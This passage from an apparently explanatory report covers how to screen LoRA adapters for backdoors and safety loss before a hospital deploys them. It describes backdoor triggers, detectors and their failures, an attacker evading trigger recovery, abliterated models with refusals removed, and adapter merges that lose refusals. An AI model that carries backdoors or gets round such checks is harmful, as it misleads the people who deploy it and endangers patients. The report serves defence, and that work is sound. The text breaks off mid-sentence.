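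When trained on the right kind of examples, PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate on seven base models, and in one test 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy. It first multiplies the adapter's matrix B by its matrix A, so its input is the same size at any rank. A version trained at rank 256 was at least 96% accurate at every rank tested from 8 to 2,048.

The researchers then trained PEFTGuard on one of four kinds of attack and tested it on another. In 11 of the 12 possible pairings, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The AUCs in those 11 pairings were between 0.66 and 0.97, so the scores were often still informative, but the threshold was in the wrong place. When the researchers trained on three kinds of attack, using a modified method that averaged several classifiers, accuracy on the fourth rose to between 90% and 95%. Variety in the training set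 evidently helps, but a registry owner can't know whether the next attack will resemble anything in it.

A detector's scores can reverse on adapters made differently from those it was trained on. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. The AUC was 0.000, meaning that every backdoored adapter scored below every clean one.

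Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found the same reversal with adapters that openly made a model less harmless or less helpful. The classifier had an AUC of 1.00 on adapters trained with the same method as the ones it had learned from, but an AUC of 0.00 on adapters whose weights Paul had calculated directly, without training. Models using the calculated adapters could no longer write coherent text, so any user would have noticed the problem. However, a registry that relied on the classifier alone would have ranked them as its safest adapters.

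PEFTGuard also needs a new classifier whenever the base model's matrices have a different size.

### Probing with likely triggers

The behavioural detector in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by Travis Lelle, tests an adapter with a list of phrases called a probe battery. The adapters in this study classify prompts as attacks or harmless requests, so wrong answers are easy to count. The tester puts each phrase in front of prompts that the adapter should label as attacks and records the share that the adapter labels harmless. Lelle did this with 21 phrases, then computed the average of the 21 rates and the gap between the highest rate and that average.

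If one of 21 phrases changes the answer for 60% of the prompts and the other 20 change nothing, the average rate is about 3%, and the gap between the highest rate and the average is 57 percentage points. If ten of the phrases each change the answer for 60% of the prompts and the rest change nothing, the average is 29% and the gap is 31 points. The gap is therefore better for detecting a backdoor that responds to one phrase, and the average is better for detecting one that responds to many.

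Lelle tested 4 clean and 30 backdoored adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Both statistics, the gap and the average, had an AUC of 1.000 even when the battery lacked the exact trigger, as long as it contained similar phrases. When Lelle removed those phrases too, the AUC was about 0.92. At thresholds that flagged none of the clean adapters, the gap flagged 25 of the 30 backdoored ones and the average flagged 26. The missed backdoors were all weak ones that worked only some of the time.

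A second trigger, longer and made of more ordinary words, was harder to find. When the battery contained no similar phrase, the gap failed to separate three backdoored adapters from a clean one. The average flagged two of the three, and the third fell right at the threshold. Lelle also found that two base models could learn different parts of the same trigger phrase from the same training data, so a battery that works for one base model may miss the backdoor on another. A battery of short phrases is also unlikely to expose a trigger that is a topic, a language or, as in some attacks that Li and colleagues survey, a long text template.

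The hospital's adapter writes summaries, so the integrator has no single wrong label to count. It could write 60 invented notes, each containing an allergy and a drug dose, and count the summaries that omit either one. It should choose phrases that will appear in the tool's real input, such as drug names, ward names, German headings and the stock sentences of the hospital's record system. It should also turn off random sampling, or the summaries will vary from run to run even without a phrase. Testing 21 phrases on 60 notes takes 1,260 summaries, plus 60 without any phrase for comparison.

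### Changes of base model and rank

Lelle also tried a weight statistic much simpler than the 20 numbers. It measures how much the size of the correction varies across the adapter's 196 matrices. Its AUC was 1.000 on the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights but fell to 0.65 on a Qwen model with 7 billion.

The cause was the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. On the larger model, changing the seed altered the statistic more than adding a backdoor did. The best of the study's 19 weight statistics had an AUC of 0.70 on the larger model and caught 9 of 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. On a small Llama model, the variation in sizes was again nearly useless, but the average size separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones.

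The threshold also failed when only the rank changed. This table gives the variation statistic for adapters of the smaller Qwen model, in units of 0.0001. Lelle had set the threshold at 1.052 using the rank-16 adapters.

| Rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | Flagged at 1.052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775 to 0.813 | 0.829 to 0.855 | 0 of 3 clean, 0 of 3 backdoored |
| 16 | 1.024 to 1.052 | 1.062 to 1.119 | 0 of 4 clean, 30 of 30 backdoored |
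| 32 | 1.255 to 1.281 | 1.304 to 1.343 | 3 of 3 clean, 3 of 3 backdoored |

The clean and backdoored ranges don't overlap at any rank, so the AUC is 1.000 in every row. However, a registry owner who calibrated the threshold on rank 16 adapters would miss every backdoor at rank 8 and reject every clean adapter at rank 32. The owner can set a separate threshold for each rank, but needs clean adapters of that rank to calibrate it.

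The behavioural thresholds transferred better. Without adjustment, they correctly classified all seven adapters that Lelle probed on the larger Qwen model and all four on the small Llama model. However, only one adapter in each group was clean, and the battery contained phrases similar to the trigger.

The weight studies also disagree about what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the strongest pattern's share was informative on all three of their models. In Lelle's adapters, several measures of this kind were close to chance, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Those adapters changed every layer, and the biggest changes were in parts outside the attention step that the 20-number detector doesn't examine. The set-ups differ too much to safely treat either finding as a general rule.

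### Recovering the trigger

A tester who can't guess the trigger can try to recover it from the model. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner has the model generate text freely, because it may reproduce memorised training examples that contain the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, with no false positives among 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

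The approach works less well if the trigger isn't a fixed piece of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of its first step on a model whose trigger was a theme, an obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to that theme. Reese and colleagues argue that such abstract triggers, and the number of possible inputs, make traditional detection infeasible for today's large language models. The scanner's results suggest that they are too pessimistic about fixed phrases, but the Harry Potter test supports their view of themes.

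*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the change in weights acts on each token in the vocabulary (about 49,000 tokens in most of the experiments), then compares the results with those from a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. This comparison is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

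The candidate is the token that stands out most compared with the clean models. On two small models, it was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method needs no backdoored examples, and the tester can check its result by putting the recovered word in front of some prompts. The method could therefore supply the guess that a probe battery depends on. So far Khilar has tested it on complete fine-tuned models with about half a billion weights or fewer, not on adapters. An attacker who trained a model specifically to evade the method succeeded without weakening the backdoor.

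### How many flags are correct

Suppose a registry owner screens 10,000 adapters, 10 of which have a backdoor. Nobody knows the real share. If the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 9 of the 10 backdoored adapters and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
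| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 109 flags, about 8%, are correct. An owner who treated every flag as proof would accuse about 100 honest authors. The flags are still useful because they narrow 10,000 adapters to 109 that deserve a closer look. An adapter that passes has about a 1 in 9,900 chance of being backdoored, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test.

Catching all 10 backdoored adapters would raise the share of correct flags only to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, with about 10 false alarms left.

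The proportion of adapters that are backdoored matters just as much. If the owner screens 100 adapters from sources it already distrusts, and 10 are backdoored, the original detector correctly flags 9 and wrongly flags about 1, so about 90% of its flags are correct.

The owner could also run a second detector on the 109 flagged adapters. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 8 backdoored adapters and 1 clean one would still be flagged. Real detectors are less independent. Lelle's behavioural and weight scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 on the smaller Qwen model, so an adapter that evades one may well evade the other.

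### What a test without errors proves

A false positive rate of 1% is hard to establish in the first place. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an adapter produces errors at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. After an error-free test, the 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that limit is about 3/n.

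Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 clean adapters per model family without a false alarm. By this rule, each detector's true false positive rate could still be as high as 6%, which in the example above would mean about 600 false alarms instead of 100. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1% takes about 300 clean adapters without a false alarm. For the 13 clean models in the test of Microsoft's scanner, the upper limit is about 21%. The short formula gives 23% because it overstates the limit for small samples.

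Lelle set each threshold just high enough to clear all four clean adapters, so the rule doesn't flag any of them. A fifth clean adapter of the same kind would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four. Lelle later probed three more clean adapters, two of them on other base models. One had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025, so the rule would have flagged it falsely.

All of these limits assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the adapters the detector will screen. Adapters that one team made with one recipe are not a fair sample of those on a hub, so the real error rate could be higher still.

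The same arithmetic applies when people read the model's output. If clinicians check 300 summaries and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be 1%, or five a day at a hospital that produces 500 summaries daily. If none of the 300 source notes contained the trigger, the check provides no evidence about how the model behaves when a note does contain it.

### Screening the summarising adapter

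The integrator's platform team should first check the adapter's configuration file for the base model, rank and adapted matrices. A published weight detector is worth running only if its developers calibrated it on the same combination, and most adapters will have no such detector. The team can instead train a dozen or more clean adapters with the same settings and different random seeds, then check whether the weight statistics of the adapter being screened differ noticeably from theirs. An unusual result doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since longer training or different data may also change the weights.

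The probe battery is worth more of the team's time because it tests the adapter on the hospital's own task. Anyone can also reproduce a suspicious result by running the same note with and without the suspected trigger phrase.

The registry entry should record the detector and its version, the reference adapters, the threshold, the score and the list of phrases. If the team found no suitable detector, it should write "weights not screened" rather than "clean". The entry should also state that the result covers only this adapter at the precision tested, not a quantized version or its combination with the German adapter.

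An adapter may fail screening even if its author did nothing wrong. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. A summarising adapter might learn to drop allergies from notes with a certain heading because the training notes under that heading never mentioned any. The team can send the author the phrase and the altered summaries and ask for an explanation. Repairs are unreliable, so the team should choose another summarising adapter rather than deploy a repaired one.

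## Measuring how an adapter made in good faith changes the base model's safeguards

Safety alignment drift (the accidental weakening of a model's safeguards by further training) shows up on ordinary requests, unlike a backdoor. The integrator can therefore measure it by giving the base model the same requests with and without the adapter.

### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

An adapter can change the effect of the weights that make a base model refuse requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular harmless datasets. Both models then answered more harmful requests, though the increase was smaller than after training on harmful examples. They suggested that the models had lost some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against refusal.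 Their main Llama experiments changed all of the model's weights, so the results don't show how much an adapter weakens safeguards.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's refusals can collapse after 100 harmless training examples, while its general usefulness declines only mildly. A team that tested such an adapter only on its own task might not notice the loss. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which suggests that the model still detected harmful requests but that detection no longer triggered a refusal. LoRA reduced the early damage, but its protection weakened with more training.

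The choice of training examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on harmless examples weakened safety when the model represented them similarly to harmful ones. Notes about overdoses might have this effect on the hospital's summarising adapter, but that is a guess.

### Which kinds of adapter change safety most

Taraghi and colleagues used their count of adapters on Hugging Face to choose common training methods, settings and base-model families. They trained their own adapters for four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They tested LoRA and three other methods. IA³ learns numbers that scale some of the model's internal signals. Prompt-Tuning learns artificial tokens that go in front of the user's text, and P-Tuning is a more elaborate version. Most of the training used two popular conversation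 datasets. Of 264 trained models, they discarded 10 that failed to run properly and 19 that had become very poor at conversation.

The safety test used 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, 30 in each of 11 categories. LLaMA-Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, classified the answers. The fairness test had 15,876 multiple-choice questions about social groups. In one, a boy and a girl stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The text doesn't include that information, so the right answer is "unknown".

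Across all the conversation experiments, the share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the results differed greatly between methods. The table gives results from one training setting, averaged over the four base models, with changes in percentage points.

| Method | Settings compared | Change in safe answers | Change in accuracy on questions with no clue |
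|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | rank 4, 8, 16 | +4.9, +6.1, +7.1 | −5.9, −7.4, −6.0 |
| IA³ | two choices of adapted matrices | +1.0, +0.9 | 0.0, −8.5 |
| Prompt-Tuning | 20, 50, 100 artificial tokens | −6.3, −8.2, −13.2 | −9.4, −26.7, −32.8 |
| P-Tuning | 20, 50, 100 artificial tokens | −15.3, +2.3, +2.6 | −21.6, −24.0, −22.3 |

LoRA made the models safer on average but less accurate on the fairness questions, so a team that tested only refusals would have missed the drop in accuracy. Prompt-Tuning did worse on both. P-Tuning's effect on safety ranged from a large loss to a small gain, depending on the number of tokens. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning accounted for only about 2% of the adapters that Taraghi and colleagues found on the hub.

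The gains for LoRA call for some caution because they narrowly missed statistical significance over the wider set of experiments (p = 0.059). Part of the average gain came from Mistral, which had no specific safety training and initially gave safe answers only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Llama. Gemma became significantly less safe across the methods as a whole. Some of the steepest drops were in adult content and child abuse content, where the base models had been among their safest, so a serious loss in one category may not show in an overall score.

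### Why studies of LoRA disagree

Li and colleagues found that harmless LoRA training raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95%. By contrast, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics substantially reduced the safety of a Gemma model and of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama 3.1 model on the same problems. Harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9% in their most accurate version.

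Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues drew 1,840 safety questions from several public benchmarks. Their mathematics-trained Llama was safer than the original model on one group of questions and less safe on another. Safety also varied with the amount of training, generally falling during the first two passes through the data and then improving.

Automated judges can also mistake incoherent answers for harmful ones. The same researchers trained a Qwen model to answer science questions with a single letter. It then gave largely incoherent, single-letter answers to safety questions, and the judge marked many of them unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers for the most accurate version rose from 27% to 49%, although much of the damage was to the model's ability to answer at all.

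Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public models instead of training their own. They compared eight versions of a small Llama model with the official chat release. The versions scored on average 4.9 points worse on harmful requests, 4.8 worse on requests for help with cyberattacks and 9.5 worse on general ability. However, one of the eight was the raw model from before chat training, and without it the first two losses shrink to 3.1 and 0.6 points. The sample also includes some deliberately unsafe models, so the figures don't measure accidental damage alone.

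Four versions of a small Qwen model barely changed in average safety score, but their acceptance of harmless requests fell by 20.1 points. One scored 18.5 points better on harmful requests and 29.7 points worse on harmless ones, so a tester who looked only at safety would have judged it much improved. In the hospital, such a model might refuse to summarise a note about an overdose.

### Narrow training with broad effects

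Training a model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained on insecure code may start giving harmful answers in ordinary conversation. An honest author could conceivably cause this by using data with unnoticed faults.

A smaller adapter isn't necessarily safer. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes LoRA adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. As the rank rose, the broad bad behaviour fell almost to zero, while the model wrote more insecure code. This may be because the larger adapters had room to learn the narrow skill separately. Smaller models did not show the same pattern, so the result may not apply to other models. Researchers are still testing how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent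 Mirage* (2026), for instance, varies the order of training for rank-1 and rank-32 adapters.

A set of harmful requests may not expose this problem, because the model can give bad answers to innocent questions. The tester needs open questions unrelated to the adapter's task, and several answers to each. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used four answers to each of 240 such prompts.

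### Models published to remove refusals

Some authors remove refusals on purpose and advertise the fact. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). "Abliterated" means that someone has suppressed the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. Others get a similar result by training the model further, sometimes with LoRA adapters.

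In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. The count is rough because an AI classifier sorted the models and nobody checked its accuracy. 10a Labs also cites an earlier study in which such models answered 74.1% of unsafe requests. But the "uncensored" label is a poor guide to how an individual model responds to harmful requests. One Llama version in Han and Takahashi's audit had its refusals deliberately removed, yet scored only 1.9 points worse on such requests than the official release.

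The hub's content policy bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. Before uploading, people must also take steps to reduce the risk that others could use their content to generate child abuse or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. The policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but Stokel-Walker points out that a model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed for either purpose.

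Hugging Face appears to enforce the policy case by case. According to its *Moderation* page, a user who reports a repository opens a public discussion. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it preferred users and authors to settle conflicts together and would intervene "only when necessary". In early October 2026 it removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, but left up others with similar descriptions and did not tell Stokel-Walker why. Removal has limited effect because other accounts make an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original.

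An integrator therefore can't assume that a model on the hub still has its safeguards. Rejecting models with obvious tags helps, but 10a Labs couldn't identify the original base model for 777 of the 12,360 repositories it collected. If the "base model" named in an adapter's configuration file is already a version without refusals, testing it with and without the adapter will show no loss of safeguards, so the tester should also compare the adapted model with the base developer's official release.

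### Running the before-and-after test

For the summarising adapter, the integrator could proceed as follows:

1. Keep everything except the adapter the same, including the base model's commit, the precision, the prompt template and the sampling settings.
2. Assemble the four sets of questions in the table below. Put some in the form the product will use, such as clinical notes to summarise, and some in German.
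3. Write down how much change is acceptable in each set. Since different benchmarks can give opposite answers, a team that chooses its limits or questions afterwards can almost always find a way to pass.
4. Run every question with and without the adapter, and keep the two answers together as a pair.
5. Have two automated judges label the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Mark incoherent answers separately. A person should read every pair whose label changed and every answer on which the judges disagree.
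6. Count the changes in both directions, overall and for each category.

| Questions | What to count |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Refusals lost and gained |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful, such as notes about overdoses or abuse | Needless refusals gained and lost |
| Fairness questions, and pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's sex, age or nationality | Wrong answers, and differences in what the summary includes |
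| Ordinary notes | Missing allergies, wrong doses and other task errors |

Suppose the integrator asks 330 harmful questions and gets these invented results:

| | Refuses with adapter | Answers with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses without adapter** | 285 | 18 |
| **Answers without adapter** | 6 | 21 |

The base model refused 303 requests and the adapted model refused 291, a drop of 12, or 3.6 percentage points. The adapter changed 24 decisions, removing 18 refusals and adding 6. If the adapter were equally likely to remove or add a refusal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

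With b refusals lost, c gained and n questions, the 95% margin of error on the net loss is approximately

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the margin is 2.9 points, so the true loss is probably between 0.8 and 6.5 points. If the integrator had asked each version a different set of 330 questions, the margin would have been about 4.6 points. Pairing narrows the margin because it removes the differences in difficulty between the two sets.

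If the written limit is a loss of 5 points, the adapter hasn't passed, because the test can't rule out a loss of 6.5. If the proportions stayed the same, the integrator would need about 1,500 questions to bring the upper end of the range down to 5. The limit is a judgement about the product. The hospital might tolerate a small loss on requests that its tool would never receive, but hardly any increase in needless refusals or missing allergies.

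Results for a single category are much less certain. With only 30 questions, one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points. By the 3/n rule, a category with no lost refusals could still have a true loss rate of about 10%. The integrator should write extra questions for the categories that matter most to its users.

### If the adapter fails

The integrator can send the author the changed pairs and ask them to retrain the adapter with some safety examples, which restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The author could also use a training method that protects refusals, such as SaLoRA. Li and colleagues found that SaLoRA raised their small Llama model's refusal rate to 99% after harmless training, compared with 95% for ordinary LoRA. It largely failed when 5% of the training data was harmful, with attacks succeeding 84% of the time on Llama, so the data still needs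 to be checked.

An integrator who can't reach the author can try to repair the finished adapter. SafeLoRA compares the base model's weights before and after safety training, then adjusts the parts of the adapter's correction that fit poorly with that difference. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 and school mathematics, the most accurate repaired version cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy only from 68.5% to 67.8%. The safest version cut harmful answers to 2.5%, but its accuracy fell to 49.7%. On a Qwen model trained on science questions, the most accurate repaired version was less accurate than the unrepaired one and gave more harmful answers, 9.7% compared with 5.7%.

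Han and Takahashi repair a model's safeguards with a small adapter, which they compute once from the official release and can add to any model descended from that release. It improved the Llama versions' safety by about 8.5 points on average, with little effect on needless refusals or general ability. The trade-offs were sharper on Qwen. They don't claim that the adapter withstands attackers who adapt to it.

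The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models immature, and these mixed results fit that description. A repair changes the weights or adds another adapter, so the integrator should give the repaired version its own registry entry as a new candidate and run all four sets of questions again.

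## Why adapters that pass alone can fail together

The summarising adapter and the German adapter could each pass the file checks, the weight screening and the safety questions, and the hospital's tool could still be unsafe. This is composition-level risk, in which parts that each pass their checks alone produce a fault when combined. It can happen even when there is no attacker and neither adapter is defective.

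### Two adapters and one safety margin

Suppose a model computes a score for each request and refuses when the score is above zero. For one harmful request, the base model's score is 1.0. A summarising adapter lowers it by 0.6, and so does a German-language adapter. If a tester loads either adapter alone, the score is 0.4, so the model refuses and the tester records a pass. With both adapters at full strength, the score is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the model answers the request.

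Both testers did their job correctly, but they recorded only whether the model refused, not how close it came to answering. Each adapter had used up 60% of the same margin. Testing every pair wouldn't show that larger sets are safe. If three adapters each lower a starting score of 1 by 0.4, the score is 0.6 with one adapter active and 0.2 with any two, but −0.2 with all three.

The result also depends on the weights. If the integrator merges the two adapters at 0.7 and 0.3, the score falls by 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.6, which leaves 0.4, and the model refuses. When effects simply add up and the weights are positive and sum to one, the combined score always lies between the two single-adapter scores, so if both adapters pass alone, the merged model passes too. The same would be true of a score that decided whether a summary mentions an allergy. Effects in real models don't simply add up,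 however, so passing alone doesn't guarantee that the merged model will pass.

### Why the effects don't simply add up

An integrator can add two corrections to the weights exactly, but their effects on the model's output don't necessarily add. One reason is that models contain thresholds. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs max(0, z − 1), where z is its input, and the refusal score falls by twice that output. In the base model z is 0, and each adapter raises it by 0.8. With one adapter, the unit outputs 0 and the refusal score stays at 1.0. With both, z is 1.6, the unit outputs 0.6 and the score drops to −0.2. A tester who tried each adapter alone would see no change, even by measuring the score precisely instead of just recording a pass.

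Models also multiply signals. The attention step, for example, multiplies a query by a key. Suppose a certain query and key are both 0 in the base model, and the refusal score falls by their product. The summarising adapter raises the query to 3, and the German adapter raises the key to 3. Either adapter alone gives 3 × 0 = 0. Merged at 0.7 and 0.3, they give a query of 2.1 and a key of 0.9, so the product is 1.89 and the refusal score falls from 1 to −0.89, even though the merge weights sum to one.

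| Example | Base model | Summarising adapter alone | German adapter alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition, full strength | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Threshold, full strength | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Multiplication, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.89 |

A real model has dozens of layers, and each one works on signals that the adapters have already altered in earlier layers. Interactions can also help, because one adapter may offset damage from another. In practice, the only way to find out how adapters interact is to run them together.

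### What happened when researchers combined sound parts

The clearest evidence on adapters combined in good faith is that the merged model can lose ability. Aharon and colleagues merged four public adapters for Llama 3.1, all of which had passed their checks that an adapter was made for the right base model and that its correction was non-negligible. In the main run, the score fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on the GSM8K mathematics problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on the HumanEval programming problems.

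Much of the mathematics loss appears to be the sum of the adapters' individual effects. On GSM8K, the mathematics adapter alone lowered the score by 4.7 points and a general language adapter lowered it by 5.3, while a medical adapter raised it by 1.6. The researchers describe the fourth adapter, for code, as neutral. The total is a loss of 8.4 points, not far from the merged model's 10.4. The programming loss is harder to explain. The code adapter alone lowered the HumanEval score by only 3 points, and the researchers tested no other adapter alone on that benchmark, so the other 15 points could come from the other three adapters or from interactions between adapters.

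A pair of adapters for a Mistral model gives a more direct test. The unmodified model scored 49.8% on GSM8K. One adapter alone raised the score by 2.9 points, and the other lowered it by 13.3. Adding these changes predicts a score of 39.4% for the pair, but the merged model scored 44.7%, which is 5.3 points higher than predicted.

That difference is only weak evidence of an interaction. It depends on four scores (the base model, each adapter and the pair), each with its own sampling error. If the errors are independent, the 95% margin is about 5.4 points. The real margin is probably smaller because all four tests used the same 1,319 problems. But an interaction estimated this way generally has about twice the sampling error of a single score, so measuring it as precisely takes about four times as many questions.

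The strength of the merge had a large effect. When Aharon and colleagues halved all four corrections on Llama, the GSM8K score recovered to 70.5%, within sampling error of the original, but HumanEval recovered only to 56.1%. At a strength of 0.3, HumanEval rose to 59.8%, while GSM8K fell to 67.5%. An integrator who tuned the strength on mathematics alone would have chosen a worse setting for code.

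The evidence on safety is more mixed. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging skill models into a safety-trained model could make it less safe. Later studies have found that merging reduced safety, improved it or left it unchanged, depending on what the researchers merged and how.

Ma and colleagues built 120 merged models from three base models, two added skills, four merging methods and five strengths. One skill was harmless mathematics, and the other came from a model whose refusals had been removed. The researchers gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed that it was.

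| Base model | Harmful answers before merging | After adding mathematics | After adding the model without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 20% | No increase at any strength; as low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 17% | No increase at any strength; as low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 48% | Between 51% and 65% with either skill | Between 51% and 65% with either skill |

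The apparent improvement on Qwen and Llama came largely from a scoring error on requests for copyrighted text. Adding mathematics did no visible harm to those two models. On Mistral, whose safeguards were already weak, it did about as much damage as adding the model without refusals. Results from the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the base model and the added skill mattered much more than the method.

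On a sample of 50 requests worded to get around refusals, the mathematics merges on Qwen gave harmful answers to between 28% and 38%, compared with 12% or less on Llama. Unmodified Qwen gave harmful answers to 48%, so merging did not cause Qwen's higher rate than Llama's. An integrator who tested only plain requests would have judged the Qwen and Llama merges about equally safe.

These experiments add one skill at a time, so they don't test what happens when two adapters are active. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) comes closer by merging every possible pair of five models trained for different tasks. On average, the ten merged models answered almost none of the plain harmful requests, which is the best evidence here that ordinary pairs can keep their refusals. However, the Llama 2 models in the test also answered almost none of these requests before merging. If a model refuses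 easily, as in the first toy example, two adapters can use up much of its margin without changing any of its answers.

Other studies merged complete models. *LED-Merging* (2025) combined a safety-trained Llama 3 model with one specialised in code, using a method designed to protect safety. The merged model gave harmful answers to 14.75% of requests, compared with 61.25% for the code model and 21.5% for the safety-trained one. It was safer than either parent, which shows that a merged model's score can fall outside the range of its parents' scores. In another merge, the mathematics parent scored 79% on GSM8K, while the merged model scored 53% with one method and 13% with another.

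Merging can also repair a model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) restores safety lost in fine-tuning by merging only the damaged layers with those of a safety-trained model, and it worked on all four models tested. But the effect depends on the other model in the merge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged chat models with their raw versions from before chat training. The merged models did worse than the chat models on a test of toxic language, with scores closer to those of the raw models, while their scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

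That paper argues that such a mixture is inherently at least as safe as the raw model. Its measurements fit this claim, but the multiplication example shows that a mixture can behave worse than both of its components, so the claim doesn't hold in general.

Few of these studies examine systems like the hospital's tool. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes transferring clinical expertise by merging without weakening a model's safeguards as an open problem. In a laboratory demonstration, *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) found that a model kept its refusals with each adapter alone but lost them when the adapters were combined. Checking the adapters individually did not reveal the problem.

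### Why the earlier checks miss an interaction

Both adapters' signatures remain valid when the integrator combines them. A signed record of the merge identifies the parts of a faulty model, but the record would be valid even if the combination left out allergies.

File scanners can't detect a harmful interaction either, because it arises from ordinary numbers in ordinary weights files. Scanning the merged model wouldn't help.

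Weight screening comes closer to addressing the problem, but it compares an adapter's correction only with those of other single adapters. It can even miss a difference that is visible in the file. PEFTGuard uses only the product of B and A, so reversing the signs of both would not change an adapter's score, but it would change the result when an integrator adds the factors of different adapters separately.

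The integrator would need to recalibrate the detector on a reference set of harmless combinations before running it on the combined correction. Two adapters of rank 16 can add up to a correction of rank 32, and Lelle's threshold for rank 16 flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

Ma and colleagues tried a different weight check, which measures how much of a weight change lies in directions linked to refusal. The share was about 99% for the model without refusals and 0.1% for the mathematics and code adapters. It was also 0.1% for another model that had lost its refusals through a different kind of training, yet merging that model into Qwen raised harmful answers from 20% to 47%. A weight check can therefore miss harm even when it comes from one part. Harm from an interaction is harder to find because it may not be present in either part alone.

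Behavioural tests of single adapters run the base model with one correction and then with the other. In the threshold example, both tests give exactly the base model's score. The hospital's tool always has both adapters active, so neither test covers the state in which it runs.

Testing adapters individually is still worthwhile because it screens out those that would spoil almost any combination. *LoRAtorio* (2025), which studies image adapters, warns that a badly trained adapter will inevitably clash with others. In its test, a single run of the model was enough to distinguish two deliberately corrupted adapters from five clean ones. The Llama 3 adapter that damaged Aharon and colleagues' merge was also detectable in advance from its configuration file. The faults that remain after such screening depend on which adapters are combined.

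### Counting the combinations

The obvious remedy is to test combinations as well as single adapters. The difficulty is how many there are. A registry with n adapters for the same base model has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. For 200 approved adapters, that is 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. If one safety test takes ten minutes on one graphics card, the times are:
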